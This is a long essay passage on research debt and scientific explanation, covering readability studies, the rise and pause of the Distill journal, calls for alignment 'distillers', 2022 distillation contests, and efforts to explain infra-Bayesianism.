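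To find out whether a review has reduced research debt or left out something important, you would need to check whether people who rely on it can use the result correctly. If they repeat a mistake that a neglected paper had already corrected, the review left out something they needed.

### Readability, jargon and citations

The evidence on writing style is the weakest because it is correlational. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues examined 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 highly cited journals, mostly in biology and medicine. One of their measures was Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives lower scores to texts with longer words and sentences. A text scoring 100 should suit a 10- or 11-year-old, and one scoring between 0 and 30 a university graduate. Scores fell by about 0.19 points a year, and the share of abstracts scoring below zero rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in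 2015.

One possible cause of the decline in readability is the growing number of authors per paper. Abstracts with more authors were harder to read, but the decline continued after the researchers accounted for the number of authors. Another possible cause is that science has become more complicated. That could explain the increase in technical terms, but not the growing use of general words such as "furthermore" and "novel", which the researchers also found.

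These formulas measure only surface features of a text, such as word length. "The set U is generic over M" scores about 79 for reading ease, close to the level of a child's book, yet genericity is the idea that Chow could not make seem natural. A distiller who replaced long words with short ones would improve the score without filling an exposition gap.

If obscure writing puts researchers off, papers with more jargon should also get fewer citations. In *Specialized terminology limits the citability of scientific papers* (2021), Martínez and Mammola studied 21,486 papers on caves, a subject that brings together several disciplines, and found that papers with more jargon in the title and abstract tended to get fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had any jargon in the title. But papers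 on broad subjects may need less jargon and also interest more people, in which case removing the jargon from a narrow paper wouldn't make it popular.

A much larger study, *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (Weinberger, Evans and Allesina, 2015), found the opposite. It analysed more than a million abstracts from eight disciplines, allowing for each paper's age, journal, and number of authors and references. Abstracts got fewer citations if they were shorter or used more common words. In geology, an abstract one standard deviation shorter than average for its journal had about 7% fewer citations. The researchers suspect that search engines are responsible, because a long abstract full of specific terms is easier to find. If so, people may not be citing the kind of abstract they prefer to read.

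*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) helps reconcile these results. It found that papers with more jargon get more citations in some fields and fewer in others, but that jargon almost always goes with less influence on other disciplines. This makes sense if specialists search for the technical terms they know, while outsiders neither search for nor understand them. Cave research depends on readers from several disciplines, so it may suffer more from jargon than most subjects.

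More recent work has the same difficulty establishing causes. Veresoglou and Agathokleous, in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology*, link the language of ecology reviews to how often people cite them. They acknowledge that native English speakers may favour certain ways of writing and also get more citations for unrelated reasons. Only an experiment that changed the wording could show whether the language itself affects citations.

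### How much of the burden could explanation remove?

Berkes and Gaetani (2026) report that the spread of new scientific ideas beyond their original field has declined substantially over the past four decades, and that research that uses more technical terms spreads less far. In their model, authors choose between technical language for their immediate peers and plainer language for a wider audience, and technical language becomes the better choice as new research builds on more layers of earlier work. If so, authors have the least reason to write plainly in the fields where outsiders most need them to.

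The economist Benjamin Jones calls the underlying problem the *burden of knowledge*. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Jones found in US patent records that, over time, inventors got their first patent at an older age, specialised more and worked in larger teams.

Better explanations could reduce only part of the time newcomers spend learning what is already known. Suppose a newcomer needs 400 hours to learn 100 ideas, at four hours each. If better explanations halve the time per idea, the total falls to 200 hours, but if the number of ideas then doubles, it returns to 400. Explanations would have to keep improving as the field grows, and at some point an idea can't be taught any faster. Learners also need time to practise, and no text can replace experience in a laboratory.

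Distillation can also reduce the number of ideas people need, as monads do for Haskell programmers and Maxwell's mathematics did for readers of Faraday's notes. This is more valuable because it also makes later work easier to learn. But it often takes new research, and many facts don't follow from any simpler principle.

Jones's findings don't show how large each part of the burden is. An inventor who gets a first patent two years later than earlier generations did may have spent those two years learning more ideas, struggling with poor explanations of the same ideas, or waiting for a suitable job.

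Some evidence suggests that writing can get worse without the subject getting harder. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, published in 2026, reports that the readability of abstracts in eye research rose slightly until October 2023 and then began to fall. It fell by about 0.3 points a month for first authors in countries where English is not the native language, and by 0.1 for those in English-speaking countries. Eye research probably did not become suddenly more complicated that autumn, so a change in how people write, perhaps with AI tools, is a more plausible cause.

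### What a test in alignment could look like

None of these studies looked specifically at AI alignment, and the Wikipedia trial would be hard to repeat there. Thompson and Hanley could compare each chemistry article with roughly 20,000 papers, while the Alignment Forum had only about a tenth as many posts after its first three years. The researchers also ran a second trial with 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics that economists use, but considered it too weak to include in their main results. Those articles got about 100 views a month, compared with more than 4,400 for the chemistry articles.

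A smaller trial could measure understanding directly. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to read either an original post or a distillation of it, give both groups the same amount of time, and then ask them to apply the result to a new case. For Wentworth's Telephone theorem, the case could be a game of telephone in which every player copies a long message perfectly. Anyone who expects only a short summary to reach the end has misunderstood the theorem, even if they found the explanation clear.

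## What the journal Distill tried and why it stopped

Researchers mostly get jobs and grants for new results, not for explaining known ones, even if a good explanation saves its readers a lot of work. Distill's founders thought that explanations would count as academic work if a proper journal published them, and that researchers would then write more of them. The journal ran from 2016 to 2021, when its editors stopped and wrote that they no longer believed this theory.

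Chris Olah's blog posts explaining deep learning had more than two million reads, and university courses used some of them. But in a farewell post on the blog, Olah (2017) wrote that this work often "felt illegitimate", because he was explaining other people's discoveries instead of making his own. He came up with the idea of research debt partly to answer that worry. He then found that others who explained research had the same insecurity. Good jobs existed for excellent explainers, but outsiders couldn't see how anyone got them, so aiming for one was very risky.

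Olah and Shan Carter, who both worked at Google, formally launched Distill on 20 March 2017. Their announcement in *Distill* (Carter and Olah, 2017) described three parts: a research journal, prizes for outstanding explanations, and tools for making interactive articles. The journal was meant to turn explanations into "real academic contributions". Nielsen (2017) explained in another launch post that the founders had registered Distill with the standard scholarly systems, and that its articles would appear in Google Scholar, where hiring committees could find them. The journal also gave collaborators a neutral place to publish. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the blog's owner, which discourages co-authors.

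Distill had strong support. OpenAI announced its backing (Brockman and Karpathy, 2017), and Andrej Karpathy and DeepMind's Shakir Mohamed joined the steering committee. DeepMind also helped pay for the prize (Mohamed and King, 2017). The prize fund started with $125,000, including $25,000 of Olah's own money.

### What an interactive article could explain

Gabriel Goh's article on momentum is a good example of what the founders wanted. To train a neural network, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its error. If you picture the error as the height of a landscape, the simplest method, gradient descent, always steps directly downhill. Momentum adds part of the previous step to each new one.

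Momentum is popularly explained by comparing gradient descent to a man walking down a hill and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down it. In *Why Momentum Really Works*, Goh (2017) argues that this story leaves many of momentum's important behaviours unexplained, though it isn't wrong. Optimisation researchers had a more precise way of thinking about momentum, but many people who trained neural networks didn't know it, which left them with an exposition gap.

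If w is the current position and ∇f(w) is the slope there, each step of gradient descent replaces w with w − α∇f(w), where α is the step size. Momentum adds a memory, z, of earlier slopes:

z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz.

The number β, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much of the memory carries over from each step to the next. If β is 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent.

Goh studies both methods on a smooth, bowl-shaped landscape that may be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Its *eigenvectors* are directions in which the error shrinks independently, which splits a hard problem into several easy ones. The *eigenvalue* λ of each direction measures how sharply the bowl curves that way. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − αλ.

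One of Goh's diagrams has three directions, with eigenvalues of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With a step size of 1, the error in the steepest direction disappears in one step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the error in the middle direction remains (0.9⁵⁰), compared with about 60% in the flattest (0.99⁵⁰). This is why training can progress quickly at first and then become very slow. Larger steps would help in the flattest direction, but with any step size above 2, the method overshoots by more and more in the steepest one. Readers can drag a slider to change the step size and see how each part of the error changes.

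Momentum makes this conflict much less severe. Putting the diagram's three eigenvalues into Goh's formulas, with the best settings for each method, gives these long-run results:

| Direction | Error left after each step, gradient descent | Error left after each step, momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Flattest (λ = 0.01) | 98% | 82% |
| Middle (λ = 0.1) | 80% | 82% |
| Steepest (λ = 1) | 98% | 82% |

The slowest direction determines the overall speed, so gradient descent eventually removes about 2% of the remaining error per step and momentum about 18%. In the long run, gradient descent can at best multiply the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here 100. The formula for momentum uses the square root of κ instead, here 10.

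Distill's editors (2018) reported that Goh also found gaps in his own mental picture by turning it into a working interface. In particular, he found that momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues in surprising ways". The last column of the table shows a simple case, in which the steep and flat directions all improve at the same rate. Goh's experience supports Olah and Carter's claim that explaining an idea can deepen it, although the editors had an obvious interest in saying so.

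Goh had a lot of help with the article. Carter completely redesigned many of the interactive diagrams, and Olah edited everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations. An anonymous reviewer found two significant errors in the manuscript, and a reader later found another in one of the equations. Slides from a University of Toronto course on training neural networks reuse one of the article's diagrams.

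### Many readers and few articles

By August 2018, Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors admitted this comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes few papers can more easily publish only influential ones. Several of the 12 also reported new research, so people may have cited them for their results rather than their clarity.

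Some articles included notebooks that let readers run and change the code in a web browser. More than 6,000 people had opened one, about 3% of the readers who saw the links. The share is small, but these people went further than reading, which a printed paper makes much harder.

Distill had more trouble finding authors. According to the list on its front page, at least one of Olah and Carter was an author on 8 of the first 12 papers, but on only 5 of the 18 later entries, not counting two editorials. Other authors did come forward, but slowly. The whole list averages about six entries a year, although two of the entries are collections of several articles.

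Distill's volunteer editors, who already had full-time research jobs, sometimes spent 20 to 80 hours mentoring for a single article. They had expected to do some mentoring because most researchers lacked the design skills the journal asked for. But the work was far more than they could handle, and some authors waited a long time for a decision. In 2018 the editors dropped their mentorship policy and said they would judge complete articles as submitted.

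The mentoring continued after the change. Sam Greydanus later published a Distill article with Olah, and in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) he recalled that the editors had spent a lot of time teaching him. He had deleted everything and started again a couple of times. He warned future authors to expect an article to take about twice as long as a conference paper, and the review to take about twice as long too. He still recommended the experience and believed it makes people better researchers.

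### The prize that apparently nobody won

The Distill Prize offered $10,000 to each winner for work published anywhere, and the original fund could have paid for 12 prizes. The plan was to choose winners every year from 2018. The first round drew 59 submissions. Several were lecture series lasting many hours, which the editors had no good way to evaluate. They also blamed their own perfectionism. In August 2018 they hoped to award the prize by that Thanksgiving.

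There is no sign that Distill's prize was ever awarded. Its prize page names no winner, and the editors' 2021 essay about closing the journal doesn't mention the prize. There also seems to be no public explanation of what happened to the money. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 and agreed to administer the prize. Its description of the grant, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017), estimated a 90% chance that the prize would go ahead even without Open Philanthropy's funding, which now looks very optimistic.

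As a result, Distill provides almost no evidence about whether prizes lead to more explanations. But the prize drew 59 submissions when the journal had published only 12 papers. The rules didn't allow people to nominate themselves, so other people presumably thought these works deserved a prize. Many people were evidently willing to explain machine learning without a journal to publish their work.

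### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill's editors (2021) announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. They wrote candidly about what had gone wrong.

Distill's editors no longer thought that publishing unconventional work in the journal did much to change how institutions treated it. They thought open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones wouldn't even if it appeared in Distill. If that is right, the journal's official status made little difference to an author's career.

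The editors had also come to believe that the lack of a venue kept fewer people from writing these articles than the effort and the need for both scientific and design expertise. Distill advised authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. Few people have both skills. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview, Olah said that he was neither an exceptional illustrator nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but may for a while have been the best in the world at the combination.

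Being a journal also made it harder for Distill to help authors. An editor might spend weeks supporting an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Advice often came too late, after the article's foundations were set. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors, which would have been fair but would have created a conflict of interest.

The editors' own articles caused a similar problem. Few people wanted to write in this style, and many of those who did were or later became editors. Critics accused the journal of promoting its own staff. The editors thought their articles were one of the best things about Distill, but they held back several they believed readers would have valued.

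Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed this partly on conflicting goals, such as mentoring people and judging them, and partly on standards nobody could keep up. They had become slower to review articles, and worried that Distill's existence was discouraging others from starting something better. They considered handing the journal over to a new team but decided to preserve it as it was.

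Some critics wanted Distill to become more like an ordinary journal. Stephen Downes reports that Kent Anderson, of the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, recommended an editorial board and a layer of management. Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously. The editors' experience suggests that Anderson's advice would have helped only if the new staff had done the mentoring. More procedures would have added to the work that was wearing the editors out.

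### What the failure does and doesn't refute

The editors based their conclusions on experience, and didn't publish submission figures or ask hiring committees how they treated Distill papers. Many of their authors worked at technology companies, where academic credit may matter less than at a university. A journal with more university authors might have given the theory a better chance. But the editors' verdict deserves a lot of weight, because they had good reason to want the theory to be true and still gave it up after years of running the journal.

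Explanations can be worth writing even though Distill's way of getting people to write them didn't last. Suppose an article takes its authors 100 hours and its editors 50. If 20,000 people read it, it saves as much time as it took once each reader saves 27 seconds. Distill told authors to expect tens of thousands of readers, so a good article could easily save more time than that. For readers who would never otherwise have studied the subject, the benefit is what they learned rather than time saved, and nobody measured it.

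A handful of people, some of them volunteers, put in the 150 hours that save 20,000 strangers 27 seconds each. Distill had the same problem as the lone careful writer in Olah and Carter's model, who saves everyone else time but loses out. The founders had hoped that academic credit would make up the difference, but it seems not to have been enough.

Paying editors might have worked better than relying on volunteers. A full-time editor working 1,600 hours a year could spend 80 hours on each of 20 articles, more than three times the number of entries Distill published in an average year. The prize fund might have paid such an editor for about a year. With two paid editors, one could mentor an author while the other decided whether to accept the article, which would resolve much of the conflict between the two roles. Distill never tried paying editors, so its closure shows only that volunteers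 couldn't sustain the work.

Paid editors wouldn't have given authors the 100 or more hours they needed. Such editors would also have been hard to find, because editing required the same rare mix of skills as writing the articles. Easier software would have helped with only part of the work. In *Why Momentum Works* (2025), an online discussion of Goh's article, one commenter suggested that conferences adopt Distill's template, expecting quality to follow. The writer Gwern disagreed, because Distill articles took hundreds of hours of highly skilled work.

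I think paid editors could probably have kept Distill open, but it would have stayed small unless somebody paid the authors too. Distill was a much better test of whether status alone would motivate people to write explanations than of whether a funded team could produce them.

### What came after Distill

Distill has not resumed from its hiatus, which its submissions page describes as indefinite. Its page for new readers, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now refers to the journal in the past tense. Articles already under review could still be published, and two introductions to graph neural networks appeared after the announcement. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) found that no publication had taken Distill's place.

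Parts of Distill have survived. The editors credited its impact to mentoring, its template, excellent articles by the people involved, and the encouragement it gave authors (Distill, 2021). The template is open source, so anyone can use it to publish an article on its own website. The editors recommended this for most papers and cited David Ha and his collaborators, who had already done so. A separate site also keeps the article from looking like the property of one author or employer. But the site doesn't provide an editor, and readers have to find it without a journal's help.

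The tradition of ambitious articles by Distill's own editors continued at Anthropic, an AI company that Olah helped to found. In December 2021 its researchers began the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles about how language models work internally. The series grew out of Circuits, a collection on Distill in which Olah, Carter and others tried to reverse-engineer a neural network that recognises images. The thread shares much of Distill's style, and Pollock (2025) lists the two together in notes on interactive articles. Its contributors can write long, carefully illustrated articles as part of their paid work. But it mainly presents Anthropic's new research, so it isn't a place for outsiders to explain other people's results.

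Two venues are closer to that purpose. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, has run a track for peer-reviewed blog posts about existing research since 2022. Authors can write a post without building elaborate diagrams, which accounted for much of the work in a Distill article. VISxAI, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI, takes interactive articles, and Distill's editors suggested it to authors who still wanted a venue. Both are attached to conferences that would exist anyway, so their organisers don't have to run a whole journal.

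The mentoring has been the hardest part to replace. The editors called it the largest thing Distill did behind the scenes, and for some early articles they gave more than 50 hours of help. A template can't provide that help, and conference reviewers normally see an article only after it's written. A researcher who understands a result well but has never designed a diagram can publish an explanation more easily now than in 2017, but still has to find someone willing to teach them how to make a good one.

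## Whether alignment needs specialist explainers

Nine months after Distill's editors paused their journal, John Wentworth asked people to make explaining alignment research their job. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth (2022) used his own work as an example. He had recently published a post arguing that the information many parts of the world share is the same as the information that stays relevant far away. He had worked out the rough mathematics about two months earlier, and the delay came from trying to explain it. He still didn't think the explanation was very good, and he hadn't yet explained why the result was interesting.

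Wentworth proposed two roles. An independent distiller chooses published research and explains it without much help, adding new examples, the motivation and the "key intuitive story" behind the argument. An adjunct distiller works with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up their current thinking. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders follow the work, and a good example may also help the research.

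Wentworth's example of an independent distiller was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles aims at a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind, but people in the field have found the videos useful too. The example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas from the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu was doing this to prepare for technical research, and expected many others to take the same route.

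Both roles require someone who can invent examples while reading mathematics, find the intuition behind an argument, and write or draw it clearly. Distillers also have to do most of the interpretive labour themselves, to save the researcher's and the reader's time. An adjunct needs to write decent things quickly without being a perfectionist, and first has to find a researcher to work with. Wentworth advised simply asking researchers, which he thought worked surprisingly well.

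### Is explaining a separate job?

Hiring a distiller doesn't necessarily save a field time. Suppose a researcher takes four months to get a result and two to explain it, finishing two a year. With a distiller to do the explaining, the researcher can finish three. But if the distiller also needs two months for each explanation, one distiller can only keep up with two researchers. Those three people finish six results a year, as many as three researchers who explain their own work.

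With a faster distiller, who takes one month per explanation, a team of one distiller and four researchers finishes 12 results a year, while five researchers working alone would finish 10. Any time the researchers spend briefing the distiller reduces the gain. So the case for specialists depends on whether they explain things faster or better than researchers do, or whether they would have done less good research themselves.

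Commenters disagreed about who the distillers would be. One thought that many aspiring alignment researchers wouldn't be good enough to do very effective research and might achieve more as distillers. But the skills on Wentworth's list are close to those of a good researcher. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most people who have them become researchers instead, partly for status, but thought newcomers could still write good, if not great, distillations as long as a senior researcher checked them for errors.

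Another commenter doubted that explaining was separate from research, because researchers also read things, get confused and gradually become less confused, though they may not write down how. And someone who sets out to explain a result may find that it is wrong, which is original research. Chan, Lang and Jenner's distillation of Wentworth's own theory similarly turned into a critique. The commenter wanted grant-makers to reward good explanations even when they contain nothing original, and active researchers to consider pausing to write them.

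The overlap doesn't rule out specialists. Universities hire some people mainly to teach, even though teaching and research also overlap. But the overlap does suggest that a distiller needs to be able to question a result and contact the person who produced it.

A mathematician raised a different worry, that specialist explainers would make it more acceptable for researchers not to explain their own work. The mathematician had worked in arithmetic geometry, where authors have to explain their work carefully, and in enumerative geometry, which counts geometric objects and where poor and incomplete explanations are standard. Accepting such explanations sometimes lets people move faster, but it leaves gaps in the foundations that eventually cause a lot of trouble, as in the long dispute over Kuranishi structures, which mathematicians use for this kind of counting.

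Wentworth's proposal also fits some alignment research better than the rest. It works well for a theorem that its author has explained badly. But a commenter pointed out that much conceptual work on alignment is a long argument, spread across posts, papers and talks, among people with different assumptions. A clear account of one side can mislead. Before Thornley's critique, for example, a polished explanation of why coherence theorems apply to advanced AI would have made a doubtful inference more convincing. Someone distilling that debate today would have to present Thornley's objection and the replies to it, which is closer to writing a review than to explaining a proof.

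Even the word "distillation" bothered people, because in chemistry it means making something more concentrated. One researcher who was happy to pay for this work could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but readers couldn't follow because the steps were too large or relied on things they didn't know. They needed something closer to dilution. Similarly, the definition of a generic set fits into a sentence or two, but Chow needed a guide to prepare readers for it.

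The following month, a critic argued that encouragement and prizes work only if many people can already explain things well or can learn to on their own. The critic thought that almost nobody could reliably produce good explanations, and wanted people to study what makes an explanation work. Wentworth accepted this criticism more readily than any other. He broadly agreed, and said the call hadn't addressed the main bottleneck, but other people were already acting on the call by then.

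### What people tried in 2022

In April 2022, an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest for students. According to *Calling for Student Submissions*, entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research, explain it more clearly, and add a new example or application. The top prize was $2,500. The organiser hoped to recruit computer science students who had never heard of alignment, involve those already interested, and "potentially" produce useful distillations.

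The contest drew 48 distinct entries from 26 universities. Each entry went to two of the five judges, all of whom worked in alignment. To correct for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average. Nineteen entries were rated above average by both of their judges. If each judge had rated half the entries above average and the two had agreed only by chance, the number would have been about 12, so the judges seem to have shared some standards for what was good.

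The winner, Adam Khoja, explained one of Wentworth's research programmes, on the kinds of agent that selection processes such as evolution tend to produce. After following up with Wentworth, the organiser reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. The contest paid $9,000 in 17 prizes and took roughly 130 to 150 hours of the organisers' and judges' time. The organiser thought this would be worthwhile if it led a few more people into AI safety. Several Berkeley students who were new to the group later joined its activities.

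That is reasonable evidence that the contest could find promising people, but much weaker evidence that the entries helped anyone understand the research. One commenter worried that a distillation could seem good but contain subtle misunderstandings, and expert judges were a sensible precaution against this. But experts can't easily tell whether a beginner could follow an explanation, and the scoring didn't include a test on readers.

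The Distillation for Alignment Practicum focused on teaching people to write. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, from August 2022, described a six-week programme in groups of three or four, each with a facilitator. Participants would spend two weeks on what makes a distillation useful and how to structure one, a week on understanding difficult material, and two weeks mainly on writing. In the last week they would review how well their ideas had worked. The organisers planned three to five groups and admitted they weren't sure what makes a distillation great.

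An applicant thought the plan had too much theory at the start, and suggested that people write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. This is probably right, because writers can't easily tell where readers get stuck until someone has read a draft. The same applicant described distillation as "my Plan B if research engineering doesn't work out", whereas Wentworth had wanted people who would specialise in it.

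From August to December 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explanations that would make sense to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety. Entries had to draw on several sources, and an organiser told a commenter that rephrasing a single earlier work wouldn't be enough. The nonprofit had just finished a contest for short arguments about the importance of AI safety, which drew more than 800 submissions, many of them taken from existing work. The earlier contest was open to more people than the Berkeley one, but it required far less of entrants, since short arguments are much easier to come by than careful explanations.

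Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, later reviewed the results of this wave of projects. Some were great, but many seemed "kinda meh", and Raemon had begun to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. People often write distillations to help themselves understand something. Raemon thought this was reasonable, and may once have recommended it, but most of these writers weren't yet skilled, so good distillations became harder to find. Raemon added that Wentworth had called for distillers rather than distillations, and that contests don't automatically produce dedicated distillers.

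A person who had written many distillations was harsher, saying that most distillations on the forum, including a fair number of their own, had been useful exercises for the writers but useless to almost everyone else. This is the monad tutorial fallacy on a larger scale. It also suggests that the projects combined aims that need different measures of success.

| Aim | Evidence of success | Closest project |
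|---|---|---|
| Train writers | Their later explanations work better than their earlier ones | The practicum |
| Recruit people | They enter the field when they otherwise wouldn't have | The student contest |
| Produce lasting explanations | Readers can use the result, even years later | The public bounties |

A mediocre distillation can benefit its writer and anyone looking for recruits while wasting its readers' time. A training programme can avoid most of this harm by having participants write for one another and publishing only the pieces that help outside readers. Writing a lasting explanation of a hard theory is a different kind of project, and a prize of a few thousand dollars is unlikely to pay for it.

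### A theory that readers kept giving up on

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions when the world is too complicated for it to model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced it on LessWrong in 2020. Many people in alignment thought it might be important, but few could say what it was.

The theory is a response to a weakness in Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities. This works well if the truth is on the list. But an agent can't hold a perfect model of a world more complex than itself, and it has particular trouble if that world includes the agent. A guarantee that assumes the truth is on the list therefore may not apply to a real AI system.

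*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates the problem with a coin. Suppose an agent assumes that every flip is independent and has the same unknown chance of landing heads, with all chances equally likely at the start. After seeing h heads in n flips, it should give the next flip this probability of landing heads:

(h + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent's prediction settles near 50%. It misses the pattern but does no worse than anyone who thinks the coin is fair. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. After the first seven flips, five of them heads, the agent gives heads a probability of 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, just before eight tails in a row. After those, it gives tails a probability of 65%, just before 16 heads. However long this continues,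 the agent starts each new run favouring the wrong side, and it takes longer each time to recover.

A betting game shows how an opponent could exploit a similar mistake. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes. Omega asks Bob one of them. Bob can refuse to bet, or he can answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth, so he expects to gain

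0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05.

But Omega picks the question that Bob will get wrong, if there is one. Bob escapes only if he would have been right about both, which has a probability of 25%. His real expectation is

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her hypothesis is a set of probability distributions covering every way Omega might choose, and she judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. Whatever answers she plans, betting has a negative expected result under at least one distribution. Refusing to bet gives zero under all of them, so she refuses.

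Kosoy and Appel's original posts didn't make the theory this easy to follow. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) was an early attempt to connect their intuitions with their formal results. adamShimi thought they were very good at giving intuitions, but that the theory was complex and relied on links to earlier research that they mentioned only briefly or not at all. It also used advanced mathematics such as functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to infinitely many dimensions. adamShimi's explanation could take a whole afternoon to read in detail, and it left out some of the proofs, partly because adamShimi wasn't sure of having understood them all.

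Two months later, Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about the theory on a podcast. One reader later thought this was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. Conversation may have made the theory easier to follow, as Thurston would have expected.

In early 2022, Kosoy, Appel and another researcher advertised for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. The job would include writing new explanations from scratch and helping with a textbook and exercises. The researcher who wrote the advertisement suspected that nearly everyone who tried to read the existing posts gave up. This researcher had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to them more than once, but still couldn't confidently apply the ideas.

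In the replies, one reader pointed out that there were informal summaries and a long technical series but little in between, and asked for a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages. Another had assumed the theory was an established branch of mathematics, and realised that the posts were the original research only after looking for lectures and finding none. This reader still couldn't say in words what the theory's central object was.

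A supporter answered that it was roughly a set of probability distributions with a good rule for updating on evidence. The supporter added that you can't just update each distribution separately, but had forgotten why. One of the theory's developers explained that an agent that updated that way might not act as it would have planned to in advance. The developer also said that the correct rule was already in a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Since the experts could clear up these points in a few sentences, readers were probably facing an exposition gap, at least on the basics.

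Some commenters suggested offering a prize for the missing explanation. But one of them thought that few people would take on such a long, difficult project for a chance at a prize, especially if winning depended on somebody else's taste. Another guessed that a few tasks of a hundred hours each might require $50,000 to $100,000, at least 20 times the top prize in the Berkeley contest.

### What it took to explain it

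Other people have written an elementary introduction to the theory and made a video series for beginners. The most systematic account for newcomers is *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a five-part series. It begins with the coin and the betting game, then teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, before introducing sets of distributions. Later parts cover decision-making over many steps and puzzles in which someone has predicted the agent's choice.

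This series was written in a role very close to Wentworth's adjunct. MIRI commissioned the work, and it continued at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy works. Its author thanked Kosoy for comments and suggestions, including the mathematical examples. Wentworth had expected inventing examples to be one of the hardest skills for an independent distiller to find, but this distiller could get examples from Kosoy, who developed the theory.

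One reader of the first part called it the "best explanation of this I've seen". A better sign that the explanation worked is that another reader questioned whether an agent needs to be able to simulate the truth to learn it, and gave a counterexample about networks of points and lines.

Suppose a hidden rule assigns each network a number, either the size of its largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of its largest group in which no two points are joined. Both numbers are very hard to calculate for large networks. But an agent can tell which rule is in use by asking about a single network with every point joined to every other. For 100 points, the first rule gives 100 and the second gives 1. The agent has then learned the right rule without being able to calculate it in general. One respondent accepted this but argued that such cases are contrived and that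 the real world isn't one of them.

In 2022 readers were asking what infra-Bayesianism was. Now they could dispute one of its premises, which people who have given up on a theory can't do. But better explanation doesn't settle whether the theory is useful. In another discussion, a sceptic suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses would also need an unworkable amount of detail, and that little beyond the basic idea of updating on evidence would help people understand advanced AI. If the sceptic is right, the explanation will have fewer readers in the long run, but it was still worth writing if it helped people find the problem sooner.

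The clear introduction also came about five years after the original posts. Wentworth's two-month delay looks small by comparison, and an adjunct who had started in 2020 might have spared other people several years of confusion. But a theory that is still changing takes a lot of work to explain, because the distiller may have to start again. An easy compromise is for the adjunct to publish short accounts of the motivation and the simplest example early, and leave the textbook until the definitions have settled.

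### Wikis, answer sites and textbooks

Forum posts are poorly suited to lasting explanations, because newer posts soon push them out of sight and usually only the author can improve them. The most ambitious attempt to build something better was Arbital, a website designed as a successor to Wikipedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was its adviser and most prominent writer. *Arbital postmortem* (Andreev, 2018) is a co-founder's history of the project. The plan was to build explanations first, then debates, notifications, ratings and finally a reputation system.

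Arbital's team chose mathematics as an early subject and got some decent pages on abstract algebra, but couldn't find enough people willing to spend the time writing good explanations. Building features didn't solve this. *Arbital postmortem* describes a rather good question-and-answer system that was almost never used because the site had no users. The project ended in 2017, and Distill later had the same trouble finding authors.

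Arbital's pages were worth keeping. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on alignment, but by the early 2020s the site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (RobertM, jimrandomh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public material to LessWrong. The team also selected and ordered the best pages, and paid test readers to comment on the selection.

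Arbital's *lens* feature, which is available on LessWrong, addresses a problem that distillers often face. Someone who rewrites a whole Wikipedia page may find that its previous author reverses the changes. On LessWrong, the new writer can leave the old page alone and add a lens, an alternative page on the same subject that readers can open in a tab. This suits subjects such as forcing, where set theorists and category theorists each prefer their own explanation. The site puts the most-liked lenses first, but likes come from people who already use the site, so an excellent lens for complete beginners could still rank low.

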